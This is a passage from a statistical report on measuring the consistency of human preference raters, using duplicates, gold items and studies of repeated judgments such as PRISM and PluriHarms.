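Most side habits are less extreme. Suppose a rater has settled tastes but clicks left without reading on 20% of showings. In an unswapped duplicate with the preferred response on the left, they choose it both times and always agree with themselves. With the preferred response on the right, they choose it both times 64% of the time and click left both times 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. The average for the two positions is 84%. In a swapped duplicate, they always choose the preferred response when it is on the left and choose it 80% of the time when it is on the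 right, so they agree with themselves 80% of the time.

| Rater | Unswapped duplicates | Swapped duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% |
| Clicks left on half of showings, otherwise careful with settled tastes | 75% | 50% |
| Clicks left on 20% of showings, otherwise careful with settled tastes | 84% | 80% |
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% |
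| Always careful, with settled tastes | 100% | 100% |

Swapping the responses stops a habit of favoring one side from raising the score, but comparing swapped and unswapped duplicates is a poor way to detect a mild habit. The third rater's four-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance even with several hundred duplicates of each kind. The live labels are much better for detecting the habit. If the project places responses on the left or right at random, this rater will choose the left one 60% of the time, a bias that is unmistakable after 1,000 labels. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* similarly combines how often people chose the first of two sounds with their agreement on repeats to estimate bias and noise separately.

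For most projects, it makes sense to swap the order of the two responses in every duplicate. The scoring software must then compare the responses the rater chose rather than the buttons they clicked, or a perfectly consistent rater will score zero. Even a careful rater may change their choice after a swap, because reading a weak response first can make the next one seem better, so a reversal doesn't prove laziness.

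### Ties, strength scales and correction for chance

Duplicates are harder to score when raters can answer "no preference". Suppose a rater judges 100 duplicates and prefers the same response both times on 70, says "no preference" both times on 12, says it only once on 10, and switches to the other response on 8. The self-consistency rate is 70% if the project counts only matching preferences, 82% if it also counts matching ties, and 90% if it ignores every duplicate with a tie. Someone who always answers "no preference" would score 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second, and would have no score under the third.

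It is best to report all four counts. Outright reversals are the most worrying, and this rater reversed on only 8% of duplicates, compared with the 22% expected from someone choosing among the three buttons at random.

On a scale that records the strength of a preference, swapping the responses also reverses the scale, so "first response much better" at the first showing should match "second response much better" at the next. Counting only the steps between ratings can be misleading. On a six-step scale without a midpoint, moving from "first much better" to "first better" is one step and keeps the same preference, but moving from "first slightly better" to "second slightly better" is also one step and reverses it. A project should therefore score the direction first and the strength separately.

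Accepting any repeat rating within one step of the original is a lenient standard. Someone clicking at random on a five-point scale would meet it 52% of the time, and someone who always chose the middle would meet it every time.

A few reversals from one end of the scale to the other are stronger evidence of inattention than many small ones. *Forgetting in visual working memory* extends the double-pass method to rating scales by treating each answer as a fixed reaction to the item plus fresh noise, a combined value that the person then sorts into a category. Under this model, a careful rater will sometimes switch from slightly preferring one response to slightly preferring the other, but will very rarely jump between the ends of the scale.

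Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed share of disagreements, and D_e is the share expected if the answers were unrelated but each option stayed as common as it was. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) applies alpha to repeated labels from a language model by treating each run as a separate rater, and a project can treat a person's answers to the two showings of an item the same way. With two equally common answers, D_e is 50%, so an agreement rate of 85% gives an alpha of 0.70. The correction matters more when one answer dominates. A rater who answers "no preference" 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between two other options would match about 81.5% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement rate of 82% gives an alpha of only 0.03.

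How the project codes the answers can change alpha. Suppose each comparison is between an old model and a new one, and a rater prefers the new model 80% of the time. If the project codes the answers as "old" and "new", chance agreement is 68%, and an 85% agreement rate gives an alpha of 0.53. If it labels the responses A and B at random instead, the same choices give an alpha of 0.70. The second coding is better, because a real preference for the new model shouldn't lower a rater's score.

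### Two formulas for the agreement rate

Suppose a rater has a probability p of preferring the first response each time they judge a pair, and that the second judgment doesn't depend on the first. They choose the first response twice with probability p² and the second response twice with probability (1 − p)². Their agreement rate is therefore:

p² + (1 − p)²

| Chance of the rater's usual choice | Agreement rate |
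|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% |
| 0.90 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.70 | 58% |
| 0.60 | 52% |
| 0.50 | 50% |

This p has to be the rater's own, which can be very different from a panel's p. If half of all raters always choose the rhyming birthday message and the other half never do, a panel will split evenly and the formula will predict 50% agreement, but each rater will agree with themselves 100% of the time. For careful raters, applying the formula to the panel's p gives only a lower limit on average self-consistency.

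Liu and colleagues start from the commitment level η. On the pairs a rater doesn't judge with care, the two answers match half the time. Even careful judgments aren't perfectly stable, so the researchers add a quantity δ for their instability. With probability δ, a careful rater's repeat answer is effectively a random guess, and half of those guesses will differ from the original. Careful judgments therefore match with probability 1 − δ/2. Combining the two cases gives:

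(1 − η)/2 + η(1 − δ/2) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

For a rater who is always careful, the two formulas agree if δ = 4p(1 − p). A p of 0.90 gives a δ of 0.36, and a p of 0.80 gives 0.64. Liu and colleagues used a much lower δ of 0.02 for their main simulations of pay contracts and tried values up to 0.20, but they didn't measure δ on people. A careful rater makes their usual choice about 99.5% of the time at a δ of 0.02 and about 95% of the time at 0.20. Even 95% may be optimistic for two similar histories of the bed.

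The formula also assumes that a rater who was careful the first time will be careful again. If attention varies independently between showings a week apart, the rater is careful both times on only η² of the duplicates, and the agreement rate becomes 1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2. A rater with an η of 0.80 and a δ of 0.10 would then agree with themselves 79% of the time instead of 86%.

### What an 85% agreement rate can mean

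Rearranging Liu and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of commitment from the agreement rate r:

η = (2r − 1)/(1 − δ)

| Assumed δ | Agreement rate of a fully careful rater | Commitment if r = 85% | Commitment if attention varies between showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A rater with an 85% agreement rate might therefore be guessing on three pairs in ten or on none. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the 85% comes from 100 duplicates, the 95% interval is about 77% to 91%, which gives an estimated commitment between 59% and 90% when δ is 0.1.

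More duplicates would narrow that interval but wouldn't reveal δ. Clayton and colleagues describe two explanations for inconsistent answers that lead to the same formula. In the first, people have a fixed preference but sometimes record the wrong choice. In the second, people who lean 60% towards one option choose it 60% of the time. A project manager would want to treat these cases differently, since closer attention might prevent recording errors but wouldn't strengthen a weak preference. Clayton and colleagues also found substantial error among highly attentive respondents, so they don't assume that people who pass an attention check answer without error.

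One way to separate carelessness from close calls is to repeat easy and close pairs and score them separately. Suppose two raters each have an overall agreement rate of 84.5%, with half of their duplicates easy and half close:

| Rater | Easy pairs | Close pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 70% | 84.5% |
| B | 86% | 83% | 84.5% |

Rater A is consistent when the answer is clear and less consistent when it isn't, as a careful person might be. Rater B reverses one easy choice in seven. If a fully careful rater would repeat 99% of easy choices, rater A's commitment is 100% and rater B's is about 73%. The overall rates are the same because rater B seems to have firmer preferences on the close pairs.

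The easy pairs should be ones on which nearly everyone agrees, such as near-certain gold items. The method assumes that raters take the same care over both kinds of pair, but they may skim the easy ones. It also needs many duplicates. If rater A repeats 49 of 50 easy choices and rater B repeats 43 of 50, the 95% intervals for their repeat rates are 90% to 100% and 74% to 93%, which overlap slightly.

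Another method is to estimate η from gold accuracy and then use the duplicates to find δ. In vision research, *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* similarly uses the share of correct answers and the share of matching answers to estimate how much a person's judgments vary.

For example, a gold accuracy of 90% on near-certain items means a commitment level of about 82%. If the same rater's agreement rate on ordinary duplicates is 75%, then 1 − δ is 0.50/0.82, or about 0.61, and δ is about 0.39. Even if fully careful, this rater would agree with themselves only about 81% of the time. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from the pairs or from the rater's unsettled tastes, and a warning about carelessness would not address this larger problem. However, if the rater recognises the gold items and takes more care over them, this calculation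 will understate the effect of inattention and overstate the effect of the pairs.

### The ceiling on matching an answer key

The agreement rate also limits how well a rater can match any fixed set of answers to the same pairs. If a rater makes their usual choice with probability p, the answer key they will match most often is the one that lists their usual choice for every pair, and they will match it with probability p. Solving r = p² + (1 − p)² for the larger value of p gives:

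(1 + √(2r − 1))/2

A rater with an agreement rate of 68% can therefore match a key at most 80% of the time. At 85% agreement, the maximum is about 92%, and at 95% it is about 97%. Clayton and colleagues use the same algebra to estimate how often survey answers differ from people's real preferences. Their respondents gave the same answer about 75% of the time when they faced an identical choice moments later, which implies that about 15% of answers were wrong.

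Raters reach the ceiling only if every pair is equally close for them. Suppose a rater has settled preferences on 36% of pairs and is evenly split on the other 64%. They will agree with themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, or 68% overall. The best possible key would also match 68% of their answers. *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* gives both limits on the best achievable match, which are r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2 for an agreement rate r.

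A project can use this ceiling to check whether its pass mark is realistic. If experts review a random sample of a rater's live work and expect 90% agreement, nobody with a true self-consistency rate of 68% on those pairs can meet that standard in the long run. The ceiling doesn't apply to gold accuracy if the gold items are easier than the duplicates. It is also uncertain because r is an estimate. If 68 of 100 duplicates match, the 95% interval for r is 58% to 76%, so the ceiling could be between about 70% and 86%.

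The result depends on the two judgments being independent. If raters remember some of their first answers, r will be too high and so will the ceiling. If raters learn between the showings, their average match with the key can exceed the ceiling. Suppose a rater matches the key half the time at first, studies the guidelines and then matches it every time. Their two sets of answers agree 50% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 50%, but their average match with the key is 75%. The formula also fails if r is below 50%, as it will be for someone who nearly always clicks left on swapped duplicates.

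### When duplicates need fewer checks than experts

In Liu and colleagues' model, the chance of agreement is (1 + cη)/2 for both expert checks and duplicates. For expert checks, c is c̄, the strength with which careful raters and the expert tend to prefer the same responses. For duplicates, it is 1 − δ. Duplicates therefore need no more checks than an expert does if:

1 − δ ≥ c̄

Liu and colleagues measure the information in each check as c²/(1 − c²η²). For a rater with 90% commitment, a duplicate with a δ of 0.1 gives about nine times as much information as a check by an expert who agrees with careful raters 73% of the time. The table below shows roughly how many checks it takes to tell a rater with 95% commitment from one with 80%, with a 5% chance of each kind of error.

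| Type of check | c | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain gold (p = 0.99) | 0.98 | 130 |
| Duplicates, δ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 220 |
| Duplicates, δ = 0.3 | 0.70 | 610 |
| Expert who agrees with careful raters 82% of the time | 0.64 | 800 |
| Expert who agrees with careful raters 73% of the time | 0.46 | 1,900 |

Duplicates are also cheaper, since each one takes a minute or two of a rater's time instead of an expert's. Near-certain gold is still the most efficient test of attention in this table, but a project has to create the items, and they cover only easy pairs.

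The advantage of duplicates over experts depends on why the pairs are close. With the birthday messages, each rater may have a firm preference even though people disagree. Both δ and c̄ are then low, so duplicates do much better. With the two histories of the bed, most people may have no firm preference, which makes δ high and removes most of the advantage. For example, if the rater and the expert each prefer the same response with a probability of 0.80 on every showing, 1 − δ and c̄ are both 0.36.

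Liu and colleagues say their method's performance depends on δ, not on how evenly opinion splits. That is true if δ stays the same, but people are probably less consistent on close calls. In the paper's simulations, duplicates beat the theoretical best case for expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close. But the simulated test used the correct value of δ, which a real project has to estimate. If the estimate is 0.1 and the true value is 0.3, a fully careful rater will appear to have a commitment level of 78% and may fail.

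One way to estimate δ is to have trusted people judge the same pairs twice without telling them that pairs repeat. If their answers match 93% of the time and they were careful throughout, δ is about 0.14. These pairs should have the same kinds of task and the same gap between showings as the raters' duplicates. The estimate may still not suit a particular rater, because some people's tastes are more settled than others'.

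### Raters who are consistently wrong

The main objection to duplicates is that they pass raters who always choose the longer response, or who misunderstand a guideline and apply it the same way each time. A rater who wants to save effort may well find it easier to follow a simple rule than to choose at random.

Clayton and colleagues discuss an extreme version in which people always choose the opposite of what they prefer. Repeating questions would not distinguish these people from those who answer perfectly. The researchers reasonably consider this implausible in surveys, but a rater who reads the scale backwards would produce the same pattern.

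Some of these habits also show up elsewhere in the data. A project can calculate how often each rater chooses the longer response, the one with more bullet points or the one from a particular model, and compare that rate with other raters' rates on similar pairs. An unusually high rate may reflect a sincere preference, so the next step is to check the rater's answers on gold items where the habit gives the wrong answer. A rater who always picks the longer response will fail every gold item whose accepted response is shorter, but a careful rater who likes detail should still notice that the longer recipe contains chicken stock.

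## What studies of repeated judgments have found

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for machine-generated text contain no data on how consistent their human raters are with themselves. The closest match to a preference rater's work is a side experiment with ten people. Larger datasets contain scores for single responses or prompts instead of choices between two responses.

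### Preferences repeated after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether people prefer AI responses that draw on stored information about them. The researchers took queries from each participant's ChatGPT history and had a model answer each one twice, once with nine notes about the person and once without. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

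Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted a repeat as consistent if the person preferred the same response both times, whether slightly or strongly.

| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
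| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

These intervals treat the 75 repeats as independent, but they came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The gap between slight and strong preferences is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22. This experiment is too small to confirm that stronger preferences are steadier, although that is plausible.

The 24 repeats that didn't match could include changes to "about the same" as well as reversals, and the paper gives no breakdown. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main dataset, so they may account for many of the 24. Because a tie was an option, a rater clicking one of the five buttons at random on the repeat would prefer the same response again only 40% of the time, so the 58.6% for slight preferences is further from chance than it looks.

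None of the 75 repeated items was judged a tie the first time. A random sample would have included 13 or 14 ties, so the researchers presumably left them out. This removes some of the closest calls and probably raises the agreement rate. The paper doesn't mention swapping the order of the two responses, so a habit of favouring one side could have raised the rate further.

The participants were unusually well placed to judge, because the questions were their own and the instructions asked only which response they would prefer to receive. Even so, they failed to repeat 12 of 46 strong preferences. Their overall rate of repeating a choice was a little below the 75% for Clayton and colleagues' survey respondents, who were asked again moments later.

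The researchers responded by excluding slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which people had stated a preference. They based this large cut on just 29 repeats. They also describe the model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated strong preferences. The model may have more room to improve than this comparison suggests, because the ceiling on its accuracy would be about 85% under the formula for equally close pairs.

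Language models that judge responses give inconsistent verdicts at similar rates. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models compare the same pairs of conversations three times with identical prompts. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on 61.3% of pairs, so any two of its runs would agree on between 61% and 74% of pairs on average, depending on how the other verdicts split. This isn't evidence about people, but models don't get bored or tired, so a repeat rate of around 70% can have other causes. All three models were also less consistent when comparing conversations than when deciding whether a summary matched its source.

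### Similarity ratings with the sides reversed

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two AI responses to the same prompt were, from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical). Participants first rated overall similarity, then a day later rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form (layout, wording and tone). In each round, every participant saw three pairs a second time, with the responses swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

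| What people rated | Same rating on the repeat | Two people within one point of each other | Krippendorff's alpha between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 (67%) | 78.1% | 0.37 |
| Form | 18 of 24 (75%) | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 (79%) | 81.5% | 0.33 |

None of the 72 repeated ratings differed from the original by more than one point. People were therefore closer to their own earlier ratings than to other people's, as expected if each person had a fairly steady view.

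The gap between showings was short, though, so some participants may have remembered their first rating. Both rounds together took about an hour, so 12 items would have taken roughly nine minutes. Swapping the responses also changes less here than in a preference task, because two responses are equally similar in either order. With only 24 repeats, the 67% for overall similarity has a 95% interval of 47% to 82%.

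Studies that use finer scales often report self-agreement as a distance. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which evaluates machine translations, measures it as the average difference in points between two annotations by the same person, where 0 is best and 100 is worst. An average of five points could mean that every score moved by five, or that one in ten moved by 50. This distinction matters in preference projects because small shifts rarely reverse a clear preference, while large ones often do.

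### Near-duplicates in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the responses used to train AI assistants often don't reflect genuine preferences. They looked for repeats in two datasets that other researchers had collected. In PRISM, people talked to AI models and scored the models' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

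The researchers found near-duplicates using a small language model that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical, and required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two items differed by 15 points or more.

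| Dataset | Pairs found | Inconsistent pairs | Pooled rate | Rate for the median person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The pooled rate counts every pair equally, so people with more pairs affect it more, whereas the median gives each person equal weight. Suppose one person has 80 pairs, eight of them inconsistent, and two others each have ten pairs, six of them inconsistent. The pooled rate is 20%, but the median person's rate is 60%. In PluriHarms everyone rated about the same number of matching pairs, so the two rates are close.

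For PRISM, there seems to be another reason. In an appendix, the researchers test different similarity thresholds on a much larger pool. At 0.9, the threshold they used for the table above, this pool contains 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% of which are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% is close to this figure, so it probably comes from the larger pool. The paper doesn't explain why this pool is more than 60 times the size of the other.

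PRISM asks people to score several models' responses to the same message, so a pool matched on prompts alone would contain many pairs of different responses, which people are supposed to score differently. The smaller pool has the same problem. When the researchers required identical responses as well as identical prompts, the number of inconsistent pairs fell from 136 to 65. Requiring the same model left 44.

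The PluriHarms total also includes differences that make sense. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of these equivalent. In each of the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, the prompts in one pair are questions about how to gain children's trust online, with children under 12 in one and 14- to 16-year-olds in the other.

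| Type of pair | Difference between one person's two ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (281 cases) | 15 points or less | 199 |
| | 16 to 30 points | 35 |
| | More than 30 points | 47 |
| One more harmful (392 cases) | More than 15 points in the expected direction | 106 |
| | 15 points or less | 255 |
| | More than 15 points in the opposite direction | 31 |

This report uses the definitions in the paper's appendix for the second type's categories, because those in the main text don't fit the total of 240. Under the appendix's definitions, people rated the more harmful prompt as clearly more harmful in 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent cases. The better estimates are that 29% of ratings on equivalent pairs differed by more than 15 points, and that 8% of ratings on the other pairs scored the less harmful prompt as clearly more harmful. One researcher decided which prompts were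 equivalent, and others might disagree, according to the paper.

The 15-point threshold is also low. The researchers chose it because it was about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores, and they describe a gap of that size as more than ordinary noise. But if those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will be at least that large. When the researchers required a gap of twice each person's own standard deviation, the rate fell from 54% to 21% in a large PRISM pool and from 37% to 15% in a large PluriHarms pool.

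None of these rates measures how often people would reverse a preference. Someone who scores a response 80 one week and 60 the next would still prefer it to a response they scored 40 both times, but a shift of two points could reverse the order of two responses scored 71 and 70. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) converts people's scores for two responses into a ranking and checks it against their direct choice between the same two. A mismatch may arise because the two questions differ, not because the person changed their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study of gambles in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher value.

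### The 44 identical PRISM cases

The 44 remaining PRISM cases are the paper's cleanest evidence, because the same person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. The researchers sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
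| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread the response or the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The percentages in this table describe only inconsistent ratings, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed. The 57% figure is therefore not the share of all ratings that reflect no preference. At most 591 of the 683 PRISM pairs were exact repeats, so at least 7% of exact repeats were inconsistent. The published counts are not enough to set a useful upper limit on that share.

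The researchers also relied on interpretation to assign the categories, considering what kind of content the person was scoring, how good the response was and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. The paper treats this strong link between content and category as a sign that the categories capture something real, but the researchers had used the content to choose the category.

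The "Hello" scores may have other explanations. If the person saw several greetings side by side, a 10 might mean that the others were friendlier. A 50 could mean that the person never moved the slider, if it started in the middle. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. The researchers chose those examples as illustrations, so the count is weak evidence, but anyone with access to the data could check how common such scores are.

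### The harm labels that flip

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent people flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This analysis doesn't use repeated items. Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the themes on which all three models agreed. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

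variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

A low ratio means the person rates prompts on the same theme more alike than random sets of prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. If one theme contains a mild request and an extreme one, a careful person who rates them 20 and 95 will have more variance on that theme than someone who rates both 90. The ratio may therefore penalise people for noticing real differences.

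People below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. To see how this affects labels, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and labelled each prompt harmful or not by majority vote, with a cut-off of 50 points. According to the appendix, 17 prompts (which would be 18.6% of about 91) changed label when panels came only from the low-ratio half instead of from everyone. Another 11 changed when panels came only from the high-ratio half.

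The result shows that harm labels from small panels can depend heavily on who is on the panel. It doesn't show that the people filtered out had contradicted themselves, or that the labels were better without them. The paper leaves open whether filtering or weighting people this way would improve a reward model.

### Why people contradict themselves

A rater may reverse a judgment for four main reasons. They may not have been paying attention, or the pair may be a close call. They may have no settled preference, so their answer depends on whatever stands out that day. They may also have changed how they read the criteria. These explanations overlap, but they predict different patterns of reversals.

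| Explanation | Patterns that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Reversals on easy pairs as well as close ones; jumps from one end of the scale to the other; very short reading times; a few people responsible for most reversals |
| Close pairs | Few reversals on easy pairs; small moves around the middle of the scale; the same pairs unsettled for many people |
| No settled preference | Reversals on pairs that differ a lot, by people who pass easy checks; answers that shift with wording or order |
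| Changed reading of the criteria | Reversals mostly in one direction, such as towards shorter responses; later judgments that match each other better than they match the first |

Inattention clearly explains some cases, but it can't easily explain all of them. One PRISM participant gave a score of 91 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which someone who had read it would be unlikely to do. But Qiu and colleagues' participants gave the top score on 46 of 48 checks in which the two responses were identical, yet changed a quarter of their repeated ratings by one point. Assuming that inattentive people choose at random, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would have to have been inattentive on about half of their strong preferences for inattention alone to explain the 73.9%. The share would be about three in ten if attention varied independently between the two sessions.

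Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people who pass attention checks still judge inconsistently, though they don't report separate rates for these people. In their statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variance in the inconsistency ratio, and differences between people for only about a tenth. Traits such as age, education and politics predict almost none of the variance. These results give the argument some indirect support because they fit the idea that the material matters more than the person, although themes whose prompts vary more in severity will also have higher ratios.

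A rater can also pay attention to some items and not others. The rater who gave "Hello" three different scores may have had no preference and so seen no reason to think about it. If so, the scores reflect both inattention and the lack of a preference, and paying the rater to concentrate wouldn't produce a meaningful answer.

Some evidence suggests that judgments of close pairs are less stable. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, though the gap could be due to chance. PluriHarms shows a similar contrast among the equivalent prompts. Only 5% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points between two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22% for questions about finding security flaws in an app and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Mostly the same people rated all three pairs, so general carelessness probably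 does not explain the difference. But ratings for the Goldman Sachs prompts averaged 6 out of 100, which left little room for them to fall.

Some people abandon strong preferences or change a rating by 100 points, as one person did for the two reactor requests. Unsettled preferences fit these cases better than close calls, which would not explain them. Political scientists have known about such responses since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same policy question twice, months apart.

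The average rating was 79.6 for one reactor request and 64.7 for the other. Random clicking would affect both about equally, so the difference suggests that people were responding to the wording. They may also have seen a real difference between "rapidly increase reactivity" and "maximize reactor power output", one of which sounds more like sabotage. The two questions about security flaws had nearly equal averages, so people who changed their ratings must have moved in both directions. That could be noise, or the wording could have affected different people in opposite ways.

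A small follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues doesn't resolve this. They had 15 people rate two pairs of reworded prompts and found an average shift of 17.7 points, with a statistically significant difference for one pair. They also report that only about 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more on either pair. Those two people would have had to move across nearly the whole scale to produce an average shift that large.

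An unstable answer can still be informative if the pair is a close call, rather than one on which the person has no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one response in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference that a developer could reasonably train on. They object to treating answers the same way when people have no preference at all, or when their answers follow features a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses. A single repeat can't distinguish these cases, but showing the pair several times, with the order and wording varied separately, could.

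A change in raters' criteria is the easiest explanation to overlook. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe a benchmark of AI-written summaries in which agreement between experts rose from 0.41 in the first round of ratings to 0.71 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If the experts rated the same summaries in both rounds, some of them must have changed their scores, mostly toward each other's.

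A third showing would help identify this pattern. Suppose a rater's first and second judgments agree on 68% of pairs. If the disagreements are random noise, the second and third judgments should also agree on about 68%. If the rater's standards changed after the first round and then settled, the second and third should agree on nearly all of them. Showing pairs again won't reveal raters who differ from each other but stick to their own reading. In Qiu and colleagues' study, people agreed with each other least about meaning but repeated their own meaning ratings most often. Stable but different readings would produce this result, but the difference in repeat rates is too small to be sure.

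Among people who pass basic attention checks, close calls and unsettled preferences together seem to explain most of the inconsistency in these studies better than inattention does. This conclusion is tentative because none of the studies combined repeated preferences, swapped responses, easy control pairs and reading times. It may also not apply to raters who judge hundreds of pairs a day, since all the participants did much shorter tasks.

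A project could collect this evidence from its own raters, but it would have to pool their results. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items and say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably. But if a rater gives the same answer on 17 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for their consistency is 64% to 95%, so they could be careful or fairly erratic. If 50 raters each judged 20 repeats, the project would have 1,000 in total, enough to compare slight with strong preferences and easy pairs with close ones across the whole team.

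## How raters come to recognise planted items

Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020), in *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, cite research showing that online workers look out for attention checks and can learn to pass them without concentrating. In another experiment they cite, training workers made them much more likely to pass the checks but didn't improve their data.

Raters can pass a gold check they would otherwise fail by recognising only a minority of the gold items. Suppose a rater is 75% accurate on ordinary pairs and 98% accurate on gold they recognise. If they recognise 22% of the gold, their gold accuracy averages 80%, which is enough to meet a common pass mark. If they recognise half, it averages more than 86%.

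### What gives an item away

Raters probably recognise planted items most often because the items are reused. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites this problem with small pools of gold, where questions repeat and workers flag them. Raters also recognise items that visibly differ from live work, such as those with responses from a model the project no longer uses. They can also expose a limited gold set by sharing what they see, a risk that *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* mentions when it recommends at least a few tens of items.

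Unusual ease is harder to avoid, because projects choose gold items for their clear answers. If 5% of the queue is gold, all of it easy, and 10% of live pairs are equally easy, then about a third of the easy pairs a rater sees are gold. If only 2% of live pairs are that easy, nearly three-quarters of the easy pairs are gold.

Some checks reveal their purpose by design. Jonell and colleagues asked people to compare videos of a gesturing virtual character and say which moved more like a human, and they tried to make their checks resemble this task. In four of the 21 comparisons, a line of text or a synthesised voice told the participant to report the video as broken. In two others, both videos were the same, so the right answer was "no difference". A rater who notices that the two videos are identical will know it's a test, but has also shown the attention that the check measures. However,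 a rater who decides that only the checks count may answer the 15 ordinary comparisons carelessly.

### How quickly a gold set wears out

A project with 200 gold items that shows each rater ten a day can go 20 working days without repeating one. If a tool instead draws each item at random from the whole set, as many could, repeats begin almost immediately.

| Days already worked | Share of the set the rater has seen | Repeats expected in the next ten | Chance of at least one repeat |
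|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 22% | 2.2 | 92% |
| 10 | 39% | 3.9 | 99% |
| 20 | 63% | 6.3 | Nearly 100% |

These figures come from the chance that an item has not yet been drawn. After five days and 50 draws, that chance is (199/200)^50, or about 78%, for any one item. The chance that the next ten items are all new to the rater is roughly 0.78^10, or 8%.

Random draws also waste items. After 20 days the rater has seen some items several times, but has never seen about 73 of the 200. The project would need more than 4,700 items to bring the chance of a repeat on the sixth day below 10%. If the software skips items each rater has already seen, 60 are enough for those six days.

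Even a rater who notices only one repeat in four has about a 43% chance of spotting at least one on the sixth day. Hidden duplicates help a little, because a familiar pair could be either kind of planted item, but the rater will still know that it was planted.

Repeating a silent gold item doesn't necessarily raise a rater's score, because nobody has told the rater whether their first answer was right. They may remember a wrong answer and give it again. The second answer therefore adds little information about accuracy, and a project should count only the first answer each rater gives to an item.

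### Comparing old gold with fresh gold

The most direct test for recognition is to add gold items that nobody on the project has seen and compare the results. Suppose a rater gets 96 of 100 old items right and 82 of 100 fresh ones. The gap is 14 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.96 × 0.04/100 + 0.82 × 0.18/100) ≈ 0.043

This is about four points, so the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 6 to 22 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but there are other possible explanations.

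The fresh items may be harder, or their answer key may contain more mistakes. A project will have retired the worst of its old items, but nobody has yet had a chance to challenge the new ones. If the rater's true accuracy is 96% on both sets, and the key is wrong on 15% of the fresh items, those errors would produce the whole gap.

Removing raters who fail checks can also create a gap. Suppose every rater has a true accuracy of 90%, and the project keeps only those who got at least 18 of their first 20 gold items right. Those who remain averaged 94% on these items, partly through luck, but will average 90% on fresh ones. A project that has removed many people for failing checks, as Meta did for its Community Alignment dataset, should leave the answers it used for those decisions out of the comparison.

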